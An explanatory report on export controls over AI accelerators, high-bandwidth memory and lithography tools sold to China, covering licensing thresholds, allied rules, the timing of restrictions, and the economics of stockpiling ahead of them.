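# Export Controls on Advanced Chips and Chipmaking Tools, and China's Import Surges

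## Why do AI chips depend on a few companies' machines and memory?

Chinese chipmakers bought 70 per cent of the immersion lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and ASML supplies almost every factory that uses them. The sales figures come from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which obtained data from five leading makers of chipmaking equipment.

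Over the same years, governments were tightening their export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods abroad. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan use them to limit China's purchases of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, the special memory those chips need, and the machines that make both. In late 2023, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed the jump in Dutch exports to a Chinese buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. How much such a spree helps the buyer depends on what the machines can do and how long they keep working.

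### From a design to a finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the huge volume of repetitive arithmetic in AI models. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its accelerators but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. AMD and China's Huawei are also "fabless", the industry's term for chip designers without factories. TSMC of Taiwan, the dominant foundry, has about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to the research group Epoch AI.

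The foundry makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. It builds up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, then cuts the finished wafer into dies. Epoch AI places this stage roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships.

A logic die can't process data faster than memory supplies it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

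Packaging joins the logic die and the memory stacks about eight weeks before shipment. The leading accelerators use TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) method, which places these parts side by side on a thin slice of silicon that connects them with short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of spending on components for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by the end of 2025, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024. Logic dies made up only 13 to 14 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when memory took its place. Logic was less of a constraint because phones and PCs use the same advanced production lines, and an AI chip designer can outbid phone and PC makers for capacity.

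Chinese companies face different constraints from companies that can order from TSMC, and analysts disagree about which holds China back most. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) ranks logic fabrication as the most consequential of China's bottlenecks and the hardest to overcome. The House Select Committee cites assessments that HBM supply is a key limit on Chinese accelerator production. Both may be right at different times, since a Chinese firm with a stock of either logic chips or HBM runs short of the other.

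### What a node is, and what lithography does

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and label it with a number in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. At a smaller node, more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit into the same area, and the chip uses less power for the same work. The number is only a label and does not measure the features on the chip. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, chipmakers use the company's standard machines for advanced chips, which print features of 13 nm, for the 3 nm node.

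Most current accelerators are made on nodes between 3 and 5 nm. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, TSMC already makes 2 nm chips, while China's best production node is 7 nm, which TSMC reached in 2018.

Moving to a smaller node depends above all on lithography. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer onto the wafer from a template called a mask, and the light changes the resist where it lands. A developer solution washes part of the resist away, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps.

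How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process. It cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines made in a single exposure.

The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In the immersion version, the light passes through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Without the water it could not exceed 1, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. With these values and k₁ at its floor, the formula gives about 36 nm. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nm as the feature size this light can print, so immersion DUV has almost no room left for improvement in a single exposure.

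Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography instead shortens the wavelength, to 13.5 nm. Its standard machines have a much lower numerical aperture, 0.33, but the shorter wavelength more than compensates, so they reach a resolution of 13 nm with a comfortable k₁ of about 0.32.

Nearly every material absorbs light at 13.5 nm, so an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine has to steer the light with mirrors in a vacuum instead of using lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, count more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers. They argue that the main obstacle for an imitator is getting all the components to work within tolerances smaller than an atom while nearby parts give off heat and vibration, rather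 than making any single component. Much of the knowledge of how to do this exists only in the experience of ASML and its suppliers.

ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, and no government has licensed one for China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one had reached China anyway. ASML denied it, and no evidence is public.

A leading chip factory needs both EUV machines and the older DUV machines, because it prints a chip's most intricate layers with EUV and the rest with DUV.

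### How the older machine prints finer features

The optical limit applies to the spacing of lines in a single exposure, so a chipmaker can print denser lines by exposing the same layer more than once, which is called multi-patterning. Suppose a layer needs parallel lines twice as dense as an immersion machine can print in one exposure. The chipmaker splits the pattern between two masks, each containing every second line. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the limit, but the finished layer has twice the density. Three or four exposures can put the lines even closer together.

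Each extra exposure takes time on the lithography machine and usually requires its own coating, developing and etching, so the factory also needs more machines for those steps. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese factory spends one and a half to two times as many lithography hours on each 7 nm wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Their step counts suggest a smaller increase across the whole chip, because doubling or quadrupling the steps for a dozen of 80 layers adds between 15 and 45 per cent. The higher estimate presumably covers only the work done on immersion machines, which is the figure that matters for a factory short of them.

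Patterning a layer in several passes also lowers yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. The second pattern has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres, and small alignment errors accumulate with every pass. More steps also mean more chances for a defect. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that 5 nm chips made this way in China cost 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

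Chipmakers that can choose EUV tend to move away from multi-patterning. ASML's chief executive has said that some memory makers are replacing it with single EUV exposures because these are cheaper, James reports in *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. He has an interest in promoting EUV machines, which ASML sells, but the memory makers are spending their own money. Chinese factories do not have that choice, and because physics alone does not stop multi-patterning at 7 nm, how far they take it depends on how much extra cost they and the state will bear. The House Select Committee states that ASML's better immersion machines can work at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, though probably with lower yields.

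### The five toolmakers

Five companies together have an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the market for chipmaking tools, according to the House Select Committee. They are ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

To make one layer of a chip, a machine from Applied Materials, Lam or Tokyo Electron first deposits a thin film on the wafer. Tokyo Electron's equipment coats the film with photoresist, ASML's machine exposes it, and Tokyo Electron's equipment develops it. An etching tool from Applied Materials, Lam or Tokyo Electron then cuts the pattern, and a cleaning tool removes the debris. KLA's instruments measure the result and detect defects, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

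Where several of the five compete, a buyer refused by one can try another, which is one reason the controls work badly unless Washington, The Hague and Tokyo agree on them. Other machines have essentially one supplier. Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the machines that coat and develop resist for EUV, according to Gilli and colleagues. Estimates of ASML's share of immersion lithography range from 90 per cent (Fedasiuk and Torres) to 98.7 per cent (AI Futures Project), and the only other established maker is Nikon.

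ASML itself depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole supplier of its lenses and mirrors. ASML has told investors that a prolonged failure at Zeiss would effectively put ASML out of business.

China's own toolmakers have gained ground in etching, deposition and cleaning, but they are weakest in lithography. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun to produce immersion lithography machines, with about five planned for the year, compared with the 129 that ASML shipped in 2024.

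### The Chinese buyers

Four Chinese companies come up often in the debate over the controls. SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is the country's largest foundry and its most advanced maker of logic chips. By 2022 it was selling 7 nm chips, though it had no EUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before restrictions took effect.

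CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) makes DRAM and plans to produce HBM at scale, which would make it China's substitute for SK Hynix and Samsung. YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes NAND flash, the storage that keeps data when the power is off. YMTC matters less for accelerators, but it is a large buyer of etching and deposition tools.

Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms networks, designs the Ascend accelerators, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. The House Select Committee says Huawei also coordinates China's whole chip effort, having invested in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies since 2019, and directs factories that are independent on paper. The committee strongly advocates tighter controls, and its language about these firms reflects that, but the practical problem it describes is real. If factories secretly cooperate, a rule that names one of them may not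 stop it from getting access to a machine.

### Why a machine is a different purchase from a chip

The immersion machine that Chinese factories could still buy in mid-2026, ASML's NXT:1980Di, dates from 2015. It is still good enough for 7 nm chips, whereas nobody trains a leading AI model on processors that old. ASML's immersion systems sell for close to $90 million each, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

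Accelerators become outdated quickly because each generation is much more capable than the last. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and the B300, which followed about a year later, has 288. A stockpile of chips therefore provides a fixed amount of computing power, which shrinks each year relative to what competitors can buy. A lithography machine, by contrast, produces new chips for as long as it runs, including designs that did not exist when the factory bought it. Stockpiled HBM is more like stockpiled chips, because each stack can go into only one accelerator and newer generations of memory soon surpass it.

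Old machines stay in service, so purchases from different years add up to what is usually called the installed base. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported that China had 343 immersion machines, 270 of them able to make 7 nm chips.

Unlike chips, immersion lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this work in China. Fedasiuk and Torres expect the machines there to remain usable indefinitely if the servicing continues, and they want governments to stop it. It is uncertain how much that would achieve. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes factories that already use independent engineers and secondary channels to fit their ASML machines with better wafer stages, optics and sensors.

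## How do the export controls work?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence before a company may send them to China. The Dutch and Japanese governments run their own licensing systems. The American rules are the most disputed because they also cover many goods that never pass through the United States.

### From a list to a licence

BIS keeps a catalogue of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, which describes each item by its technical properties. AI chips come under entry 3A090, and the most advanced chipmaking tools under 3B001. An exporter checks whether its product matches an entry, and then whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. China is in group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, so exporters need licences to send it many items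 that they can ship to Germany without one.

A licence requirement only obliges the exporter to apply for a licence. Whether BIS grants it depends on the licensing policy, which BIS sets separately. Under a presumption of approval, BIS normally grants the licence. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application individually. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can make an exceptional case. When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it chose a presumption of denial for China. For some other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, it chose a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China.

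A government can therefore loosen a control without changing what is on the list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for payments to the US government. The H200's performance is more than three times the main performance threshold.

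### Which AI chips need a licence

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Most AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so they get roughly the same score at both bit lengths. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

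A second measure relates that score to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the thresholds that took effect that November. A data-centre chip is in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter of a lower-tier chip can notify BIS instead of applying for a licence, and may ship if BIS does not object within 25 days.

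Nvidia's specifications for three of its chips show how the thresholds work:

| | A100 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Tier under the 2023 thresholds | Top | Top | None |

The A100's TPP is only 4 per cent above the 4,800 threshold, while the H100's is more than three times the threshold. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 that would put it in the lower tier. A chip can also fall into that tier if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2, but the H20 meets only the first of these conditions. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market from the same large die as the H100, with much of the circuitry switched off. This lowered the TPP but left the area unchanged, so the density fell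 too.

BIS introduced the density measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each fall below the TPP threshold of 4,800. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 would together match that threshold, so a chip with that TPP is in the top tier if its die is no larger than about 270 square millimetres, a third of the size of an H100's.

The original rule of October 2022 had a different weakness. It applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the processing speed, slowed the connection, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS concluded that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the connection speed from the test.

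The thresholds still leave out memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 for the original H100, and can read it faster. This makes the H20 more useful for running trained models than its TPP suggests, because fetching data often takes longer than the arithmetic. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, even though it fell below the thresholds.

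BIS has also controlled HBM sold separately from a processor since December 2024. The rule covers stacks that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. Every stack in production at the time exceeded that limit.

### How US rules apply to goods made abroad

The United States claims authority over foreign-made goods, such as ASML's machines and the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia, if they contain enough American parts or were made with American technology.

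A foreign product going to China normally comes under US rules if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. A share at or below that is considered *de minimis*, or too small to count.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control a foreign-made product because of the technology or tools used to make it. TSMC's factories use American tools, so the United States can require a licence for an accelerator that TSMC makes for a Chinese designer, even if the chip contains no American parts. Because a Chinese designer might try to hide its involvement by using another company, foundries have had to presume since January 2025 that an advanced chip from a designer without BIS's approval is a restricted AI chip, unless they can show otherwise.

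In December 2024 BIS applied the same approach to foreign chipmaking tools. Under its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), a tool can come under US rules if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, if it was made in a factory that uses American-derived equipment, or if it contains even one component from such a factory. BIS presumes that every integrated circuit comes from such a factory, because American tools are so common in chip factories. Practically all modern chipmaking machines contain integrated circuits, so the rule could cover nearly all of them. BIS also abolished the 25 per cent allowance for the tools concerned if they contain an American chip.

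But BIS then exempted the countries where the main foreign toolmakers are based. *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. Under these rules, ASML and Tokyo Electron can generally ship from their home countries with only their own governments' permission and no American licence. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list.

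BIS reasoned that the exempt governments belong to international export-control arrangements and can control the tools themselves. But the think tank CSIS points out in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that their rules don't fully match the American ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that foreign toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies while Washington tightened controls on their American competitors. The committee wants the United States to extend its rules to allied tools if allied governments don't align their own, and argues that existing law already permits this. If the committee is right about the law, the exemption is a diplomatic choice, and Washington can threaten in negotiations to end it.

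Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the equipment is entirely foreign. Support includes authorising or delivering a shipment and servicing a machine. In 2023, BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese developer can use a restricted chip without importing it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

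A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer would use to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. BIS (2026) presented the change as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

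Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though it exempts many sales to American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable.

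With the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it.

### Controls on a country and controls on a buyer

A country-wide control requires a licence for an item no matter who in China is buying it. The Dutch controls on EUV machines and ASML's newer immersion machines work this way in practice. An end-user control applies only to certain buyers. The main American control of this kind is the Entity List, a register of companies and other organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers may be able to buy without one.

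BIS also controls some goods by their intended use. Sellers need a licence for any item under US rules if they know that a factory in China will use it to make "advanced-node" chips. The term covers logic chips at roughly the 16/14 nm node and below, and NAND flash with 128 or more layers of memory cells. For DRAM, BIS used to apply an 18 nm limit, but manufacturers could stay within it and still increase capacity by using more compact cells or stacking them. In December 2024 BIS replaced the 18 nm limit with limits on cell size and memory density, which also bring HBM under the definition.

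These controls leave a gap because many tools are "node-agnostic", meaning they work for both older and newer generations of chips. For example, a Chinese company that isn't on the Entity List might order an etching tool to make 28 nm chips for cars. If no country-wide control covers the tool, the seller needs a licence only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer plans to make advanced chips. Once the tool is in China, the buyer could use it for 7 nm production or pass it to a listed company. Either change may require a licence from BIS, but BIS can enforce that requirement only if it finds out about the change.

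The wording of SMIC's original listing limited its reach. In December 2020 BIS applied its strictest licensing policy to "items uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", which it defined as 10 nm and below. A machine that can also make 28 nm chips is not uniquely required for 10 nm ones, so the strictest policy did not cover it. The House Select Committee calls SMIC's licensing policy permissive and notes that BIS later approved sales of chipmaking equipment to the company.

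Unlisted companies can also take the place of listed buyers. The committee says that Lam Research may have shifted some of its sales between 2023 and 2024 from listed companies to substitutes that BIS did not restrict until later. It does not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law, and the sales may have been legal if the new buyers were unlisted at the time.

BIS has published warning signs that sellers must investigate. One is a new customer whose managers or senior engineers overlap with those of a listed company. Another is an order for equipment that the seller originally customised for a company now on the list. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a chipmaker could make advanced chips in one building and order tools for the one next door, supposedly for ordinary production. Under the 2024 guidance, sellers must therefore treat physically connected buildings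 as one facility unless they can show that the building receiving the tools doesn't make advanced chips.

BIS accepts some of this complexity because it wants to restrict advanced production without disrupting the much larger trade in ordinary chips. In 2024 it created an exception that lets a listed factory keep buying older equipment if the seller gives 45 days' notice and confirms every year that the factory isn't using it for advanced chips. Only one factory was eligible at first. The House Select Committee would instead put country-wide controls on all tools that can process 300 mm wafers. A bill introduced in April 2026 would also tighten the tool controls and seek to align allied rules, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

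### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, an Entity List restriction generally covered only the company it named. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS listed it too. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies held a combined stake of at least 50 per cent. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a chipmaker and another owned 25 per cent, the chipmaker would face the same restrictions. Sellers now had to check who owned a customer as well as the customer's name.

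Even this Affiliates Rule depends on formal ownership, so it would not cover a factory that Huawei directs without owning.

The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the US-China truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that Beijing likewise extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities for two months, citing the latest trade talks.

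As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is suspended, but it will resume in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. Subsidiaries of listed companies therefore know the date by which they may need to finish their purchases.

### How much warning each tool rule gave

The table lists the main restrictions on chipmaking tools in the order they took effect. The gap is the time from the first official announcement to the date companies had to comply.

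| Restriction | Announced | In effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands withdraws EUV licence for SMIC | No public announcement | July 2019 | None |
| US adds SMIC to the Entity List | 18 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 | None |
| US restricts advanced tools, support by Americans, and AI chips | 7 October 2022 | 7 October (tools), 12 October (support), 21 October (chips) 2022 | 0 to 14 days |
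| Japan restricts 23 types of tool | 31 March 2023; final rule 23 May | 23 July 2023 | 114 days |
| Netherlands restricts newer immersion machines | 8 March 2023; final rule 30 June | 1 September 2023 | 177 days |
| US expands tool and chip controls | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 days |
| Netherlands restricts older immersion machines | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 day |
| US extends rules to more foreign tools and HBM | 2 December 2024 | Partly 2 December, mostly 31 December 2024 | Up to 29 days |

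American persuasion led to the Dutch decision on EUV in July 2019, according to CSIS, which cites Reuters. ASML never delivered the EUV machine to SMIC. BIS introduced its first broad rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in stages, and the controls on tools took effect immediately. It added more types of tool a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

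Some companies asked BIS to delay new rules for longer so that they would have time to understand them. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay to the October 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers "substantial time to acquire key pieces" of chipmaking equipment and let them stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS set a delay of about 30 days for most of the 2023 changes.

The Dutch government's controls on immersion machines, the machines Chinese factories needed most, took effect on 1 September 2023, almost exactly six months after they were first announced. BIS had warned about a delay of that length. The government then granted ASML licences to keep delivering the newer machines until the end of the year, almost ten months after the first announcement.

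The official gaps also understate how much warning buyers had. News organisations reported in January 2023 that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join the American controls, weeks before either government announced its plans. Before the one-day gap in September 2024, Chinese buyers had almost a year's notice that governments were targeting ASML's older immersion machines, because the United States had abolished the 25 per cent allowance for those machines in October 2023 if they were going to factories that made advanced chips. CSIS adds that the US government has said since 2022 that it will update its controls every year, so buyers could expect further restrictions even when no government had announced any.

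## Why would a coming restriction raise imports?

A restriction lowers imports once it takes effect, but buyers who expect it have a reason to order sooner. Economists call this front-running or frontloading, mostly in work on tariffs. An export control gives a stronger motive than most tariffs, because a tariff only raises the price, while a refused licence can leave the buyer without the goods.

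Even an unlikely threat can affect trade. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States decided every year whether to keep its low tariffs on Chinese goods. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024), in *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, found that trade rose before each decision and fell after the renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62 per cent of the possible tariff change, so a threatened increase of 30 per cent would correspond to a swing of about 19 per cent. Trade responded this way even though importers apparently put the chance of losing the low tariffs at only about 3.2 per cent a year.

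### The break-even chance of denial

A buyer who orders early pays for the capital tied up in the goods, for storage, and for whatever value the goods lose while they wait. A buyer who holds off saves all that but risks being refused. Ordering early pays if

chance of denial × loss if denied > cost of holding the goods

Suppose a chipmaker will need a €60 million machine in two years and can borrow at 8 per cent a year. (All the numbers here are invented.) Buying now costs about €10 million in interest, or 60 × (1.08² − 1). If being refused the machine later would cost the company €100 million in lost profit, net of the purchase price saved, buying now is worthwhile when the chance of denial exceeds about 10 per cent.

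Storage and obsolescence raise that threshold. If the company were instead buying €60 million of AI chips that lose 30 per cent of their value each year, storing them for two years would cost it about €31 million on top of the interest, and the threshold would rise to about 41 per cent. Using the goods immediately lowers the threshold, since their earnings offset the interest.

The same calculation also limits how many machines are worth buying early. The first machine protects the factory's most profitable production, and each additional machine protects less valuable production. If the tenth machine would save the company only €20 million, buying it early makes sense only if the chance of denial is above 50 per cent.

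Once a government has announced a firm date, buyers may be almost certain to be refused equipment after it, so they have to decide how far ahead to buy. At 8 per cent interest, the €60 million machine would be worth buying even if the factory had no use for it for 12 years. Obsolescence would shorten that period considerably, but a buyer facing a deadline could still plausibly order several years' worth of equipment at once.

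### Buying sooner and buying more

Some early purchases only replace later ones, but others, such as spare machines a factory buys as insurance, increase the buyer's total purchases. The table shows invented import figures for a buyer who normally buys 10 machines a year and expects a restriction after year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
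| No restriction expected | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Purchases only shifted forward | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Purchases also enlarged | 10 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 70 |

Imports in year 3 grow by 200 per cent if the buyer only shifts purchases and by 300 per cent if it also enlarges them. An analyst can't tell from the growth figure alone which buyer produced it, because a buyer who only shifts purchases, but brings forward three years of them instead of two, also imports 40 machines in year 3, which is 300 per cent growth. The next year's figures help little, because imports fall by 100 per cent if the buyer only shifted purchases and by 88 per cent if it also enlarged them.

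The cumulative total eventually shows the difference between the two buyers. At the end of year 3, both have more than the 30 machines they would otherwise have had. By the end of year 5, the buyer who only shifted purchases is back to the normal total of 50, while the other still has 20 more. But the count has to cover enough years, because the buyer who brought forward three years of purchases would still be 10 machines ahead after year 5 and would be level only after year 6.

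In *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, Mian and Sufi (2010) applied this reasoning to "Cash for Clunkers", an American programme that paid people to trade in old cars for new ones. The programme led to 360,000 extra purchases in July and August 2009. By March 2010, lower sales had almost cancelled out that increase, so the programme had mostly changed the timing of car purchases.

Export controls make the comparison harder because drivers could buy a car whenever they liked, whereas a Chinese factory that imports nothing in year 4 may have all the machines it wants or may have had its orders refused. We can still tell from the total how much equipment the factory obtained, but not how much more it would have bought if allowed.

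The analyst also has to estimate what the buyer would have bought without the threat, and other changes can distort that estimate. American imports rose in 2025 despite the highest tariffs since the Great Depression. In the model in *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026), they would have fallen by 10 per cent without an AI-driven investment boom. China was expanding its chip industry anyway, so an analyst using a flat baseline like the one in the table would mistake ordinary growth for a response to the controls.

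Imports also don't measure how much buyers use. Khan and Khederlarian (2019), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, studied the opposite case, in which the North American Free Trade Agreement cut tariffs on a published schedule. Importers put off buying and ran down their stocks. For each percentage point of an approaching cut, American imports from Mexico dropped by 6 per cent in November and December, then jumped by 12 per cent in the first months after the cut. Assuming that buyers used imports as soon as they arrived exaggerated the one-year response to tariffs by 68 per cent.

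Buying machines earlier has lasting effects even if the buyer does not buy more of them. If each year's machines in the table arrive on 1 January and run continuously, the buyer who expects no restriction gets 150 machine-years of work from 50 machines by the end of year 5. The buyer who only moves purchases earlier gets 180 from the same number of machines, and the buyer who increases purchases gets 225.

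### What makes a surge larger

A long gap between announcing a restriction and applying it gives more orders time to arrive. *Tariff Front-Running* (Carreras-Valle and Lee, 2026) uses import records of individual American firms to study the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, which came about a year after the government opened the investigations behind them. Imports and inventories began to rise about a year before the tariffs, so firms were reacting to the investigations before a final decision. A gap of a few months can be enough for goods that ship quickly. The United States announced new tariffs on Chinese goods in May 2024 and applied them that September. *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?* (Cook and Dzholos, 2025) found that imports of Chinese electric-vehicle batteries rose by 15 per cent after the announcement. Cook and Dzholos chose batteries partly because American buyers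 would struggle to find them elsewhere.

Purchases of durable goods can surge more than purchases of perishable ones. A machine that will run for 20 years is worth nearly the same to its owner whether it arrives this year or next, so a small advantage in buying now can lead firms to make many purchases earlier. House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, describe firms' willingness to change the timing of such purchases as "nearly infinite". They tested the idea on a temporary American tax break for new equipment and found that investment in qualifying equipment rose sharply.

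House and Shapiro also found no sign that the extra demand had raised equipment prices, which suggests that suppliers could expand output fairly easily. A lithography company can't do that at short notice, but it can change who gets its machines first. Lu and Milkov (2026), in *Understanding China's 2024–25 Export Frontloading from the Lens of Product-Level Export Baskets*, found that Chinese exporters similarly diverted goods to the United States from other countries until March 2025, before the American tariffs, then sent more to those countries in April and May, apparently to fill delayed orders. A Chinese chipmaker can therefore get more machines than usual if ASML's other customers are willing to wait, or if it pays for a place in the queue. In 2022 SMIC raised its planned capital spending from $5 billion to $6.6 billion, mainly because it had to prepay for equipment with long delivery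 times, according to DigiTimes.

State finance reduces the cost of holding machines. If a state bank lent to the chipmaker in the earlier example at 3 per cent instead of 8, two years of interest would come to €3.7 million, and buying early would be worthwhile if the chance of denial were above about 4 per cent. A government may also subsidise a stockpile that would not make commercial sense, because it counts losses that a company would ignore, such as delays to other firms that need the company's chips.

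Buyers who expect further controls have reason to stock up on goods that no rule yet covers. The South China Morning Post reported that SMIC sped up its equipment purchases after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and that its co-chief executive described geopolitics as a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect.

A coming restriction can raise imports only if sellers are willing to sell. In *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, Afesorgbor (2016) compared threatened and imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the countries involved, while threats increased it, which Afesorgbor tentatively attributes to stockpiling. But in *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its imports of goods sanctioned after April 2022 fell many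 months before the sanctions applied. Imports of goods that looked likely to be sanctioned but never were also fell. That decline accounted for two-thirds of the roughly $36 billion in imports that Russia lost through the later sanctions and the threat of them.

A supplier who expects a trade to become illegal may leave early, especially if the customer is at war and other companies are leaving too. Toolmakers had much less reason to abandon China, where they had large legal sales and no general embargo to fear. Still, the Russian case suggests that a threatened restriction does not always produce a surge.

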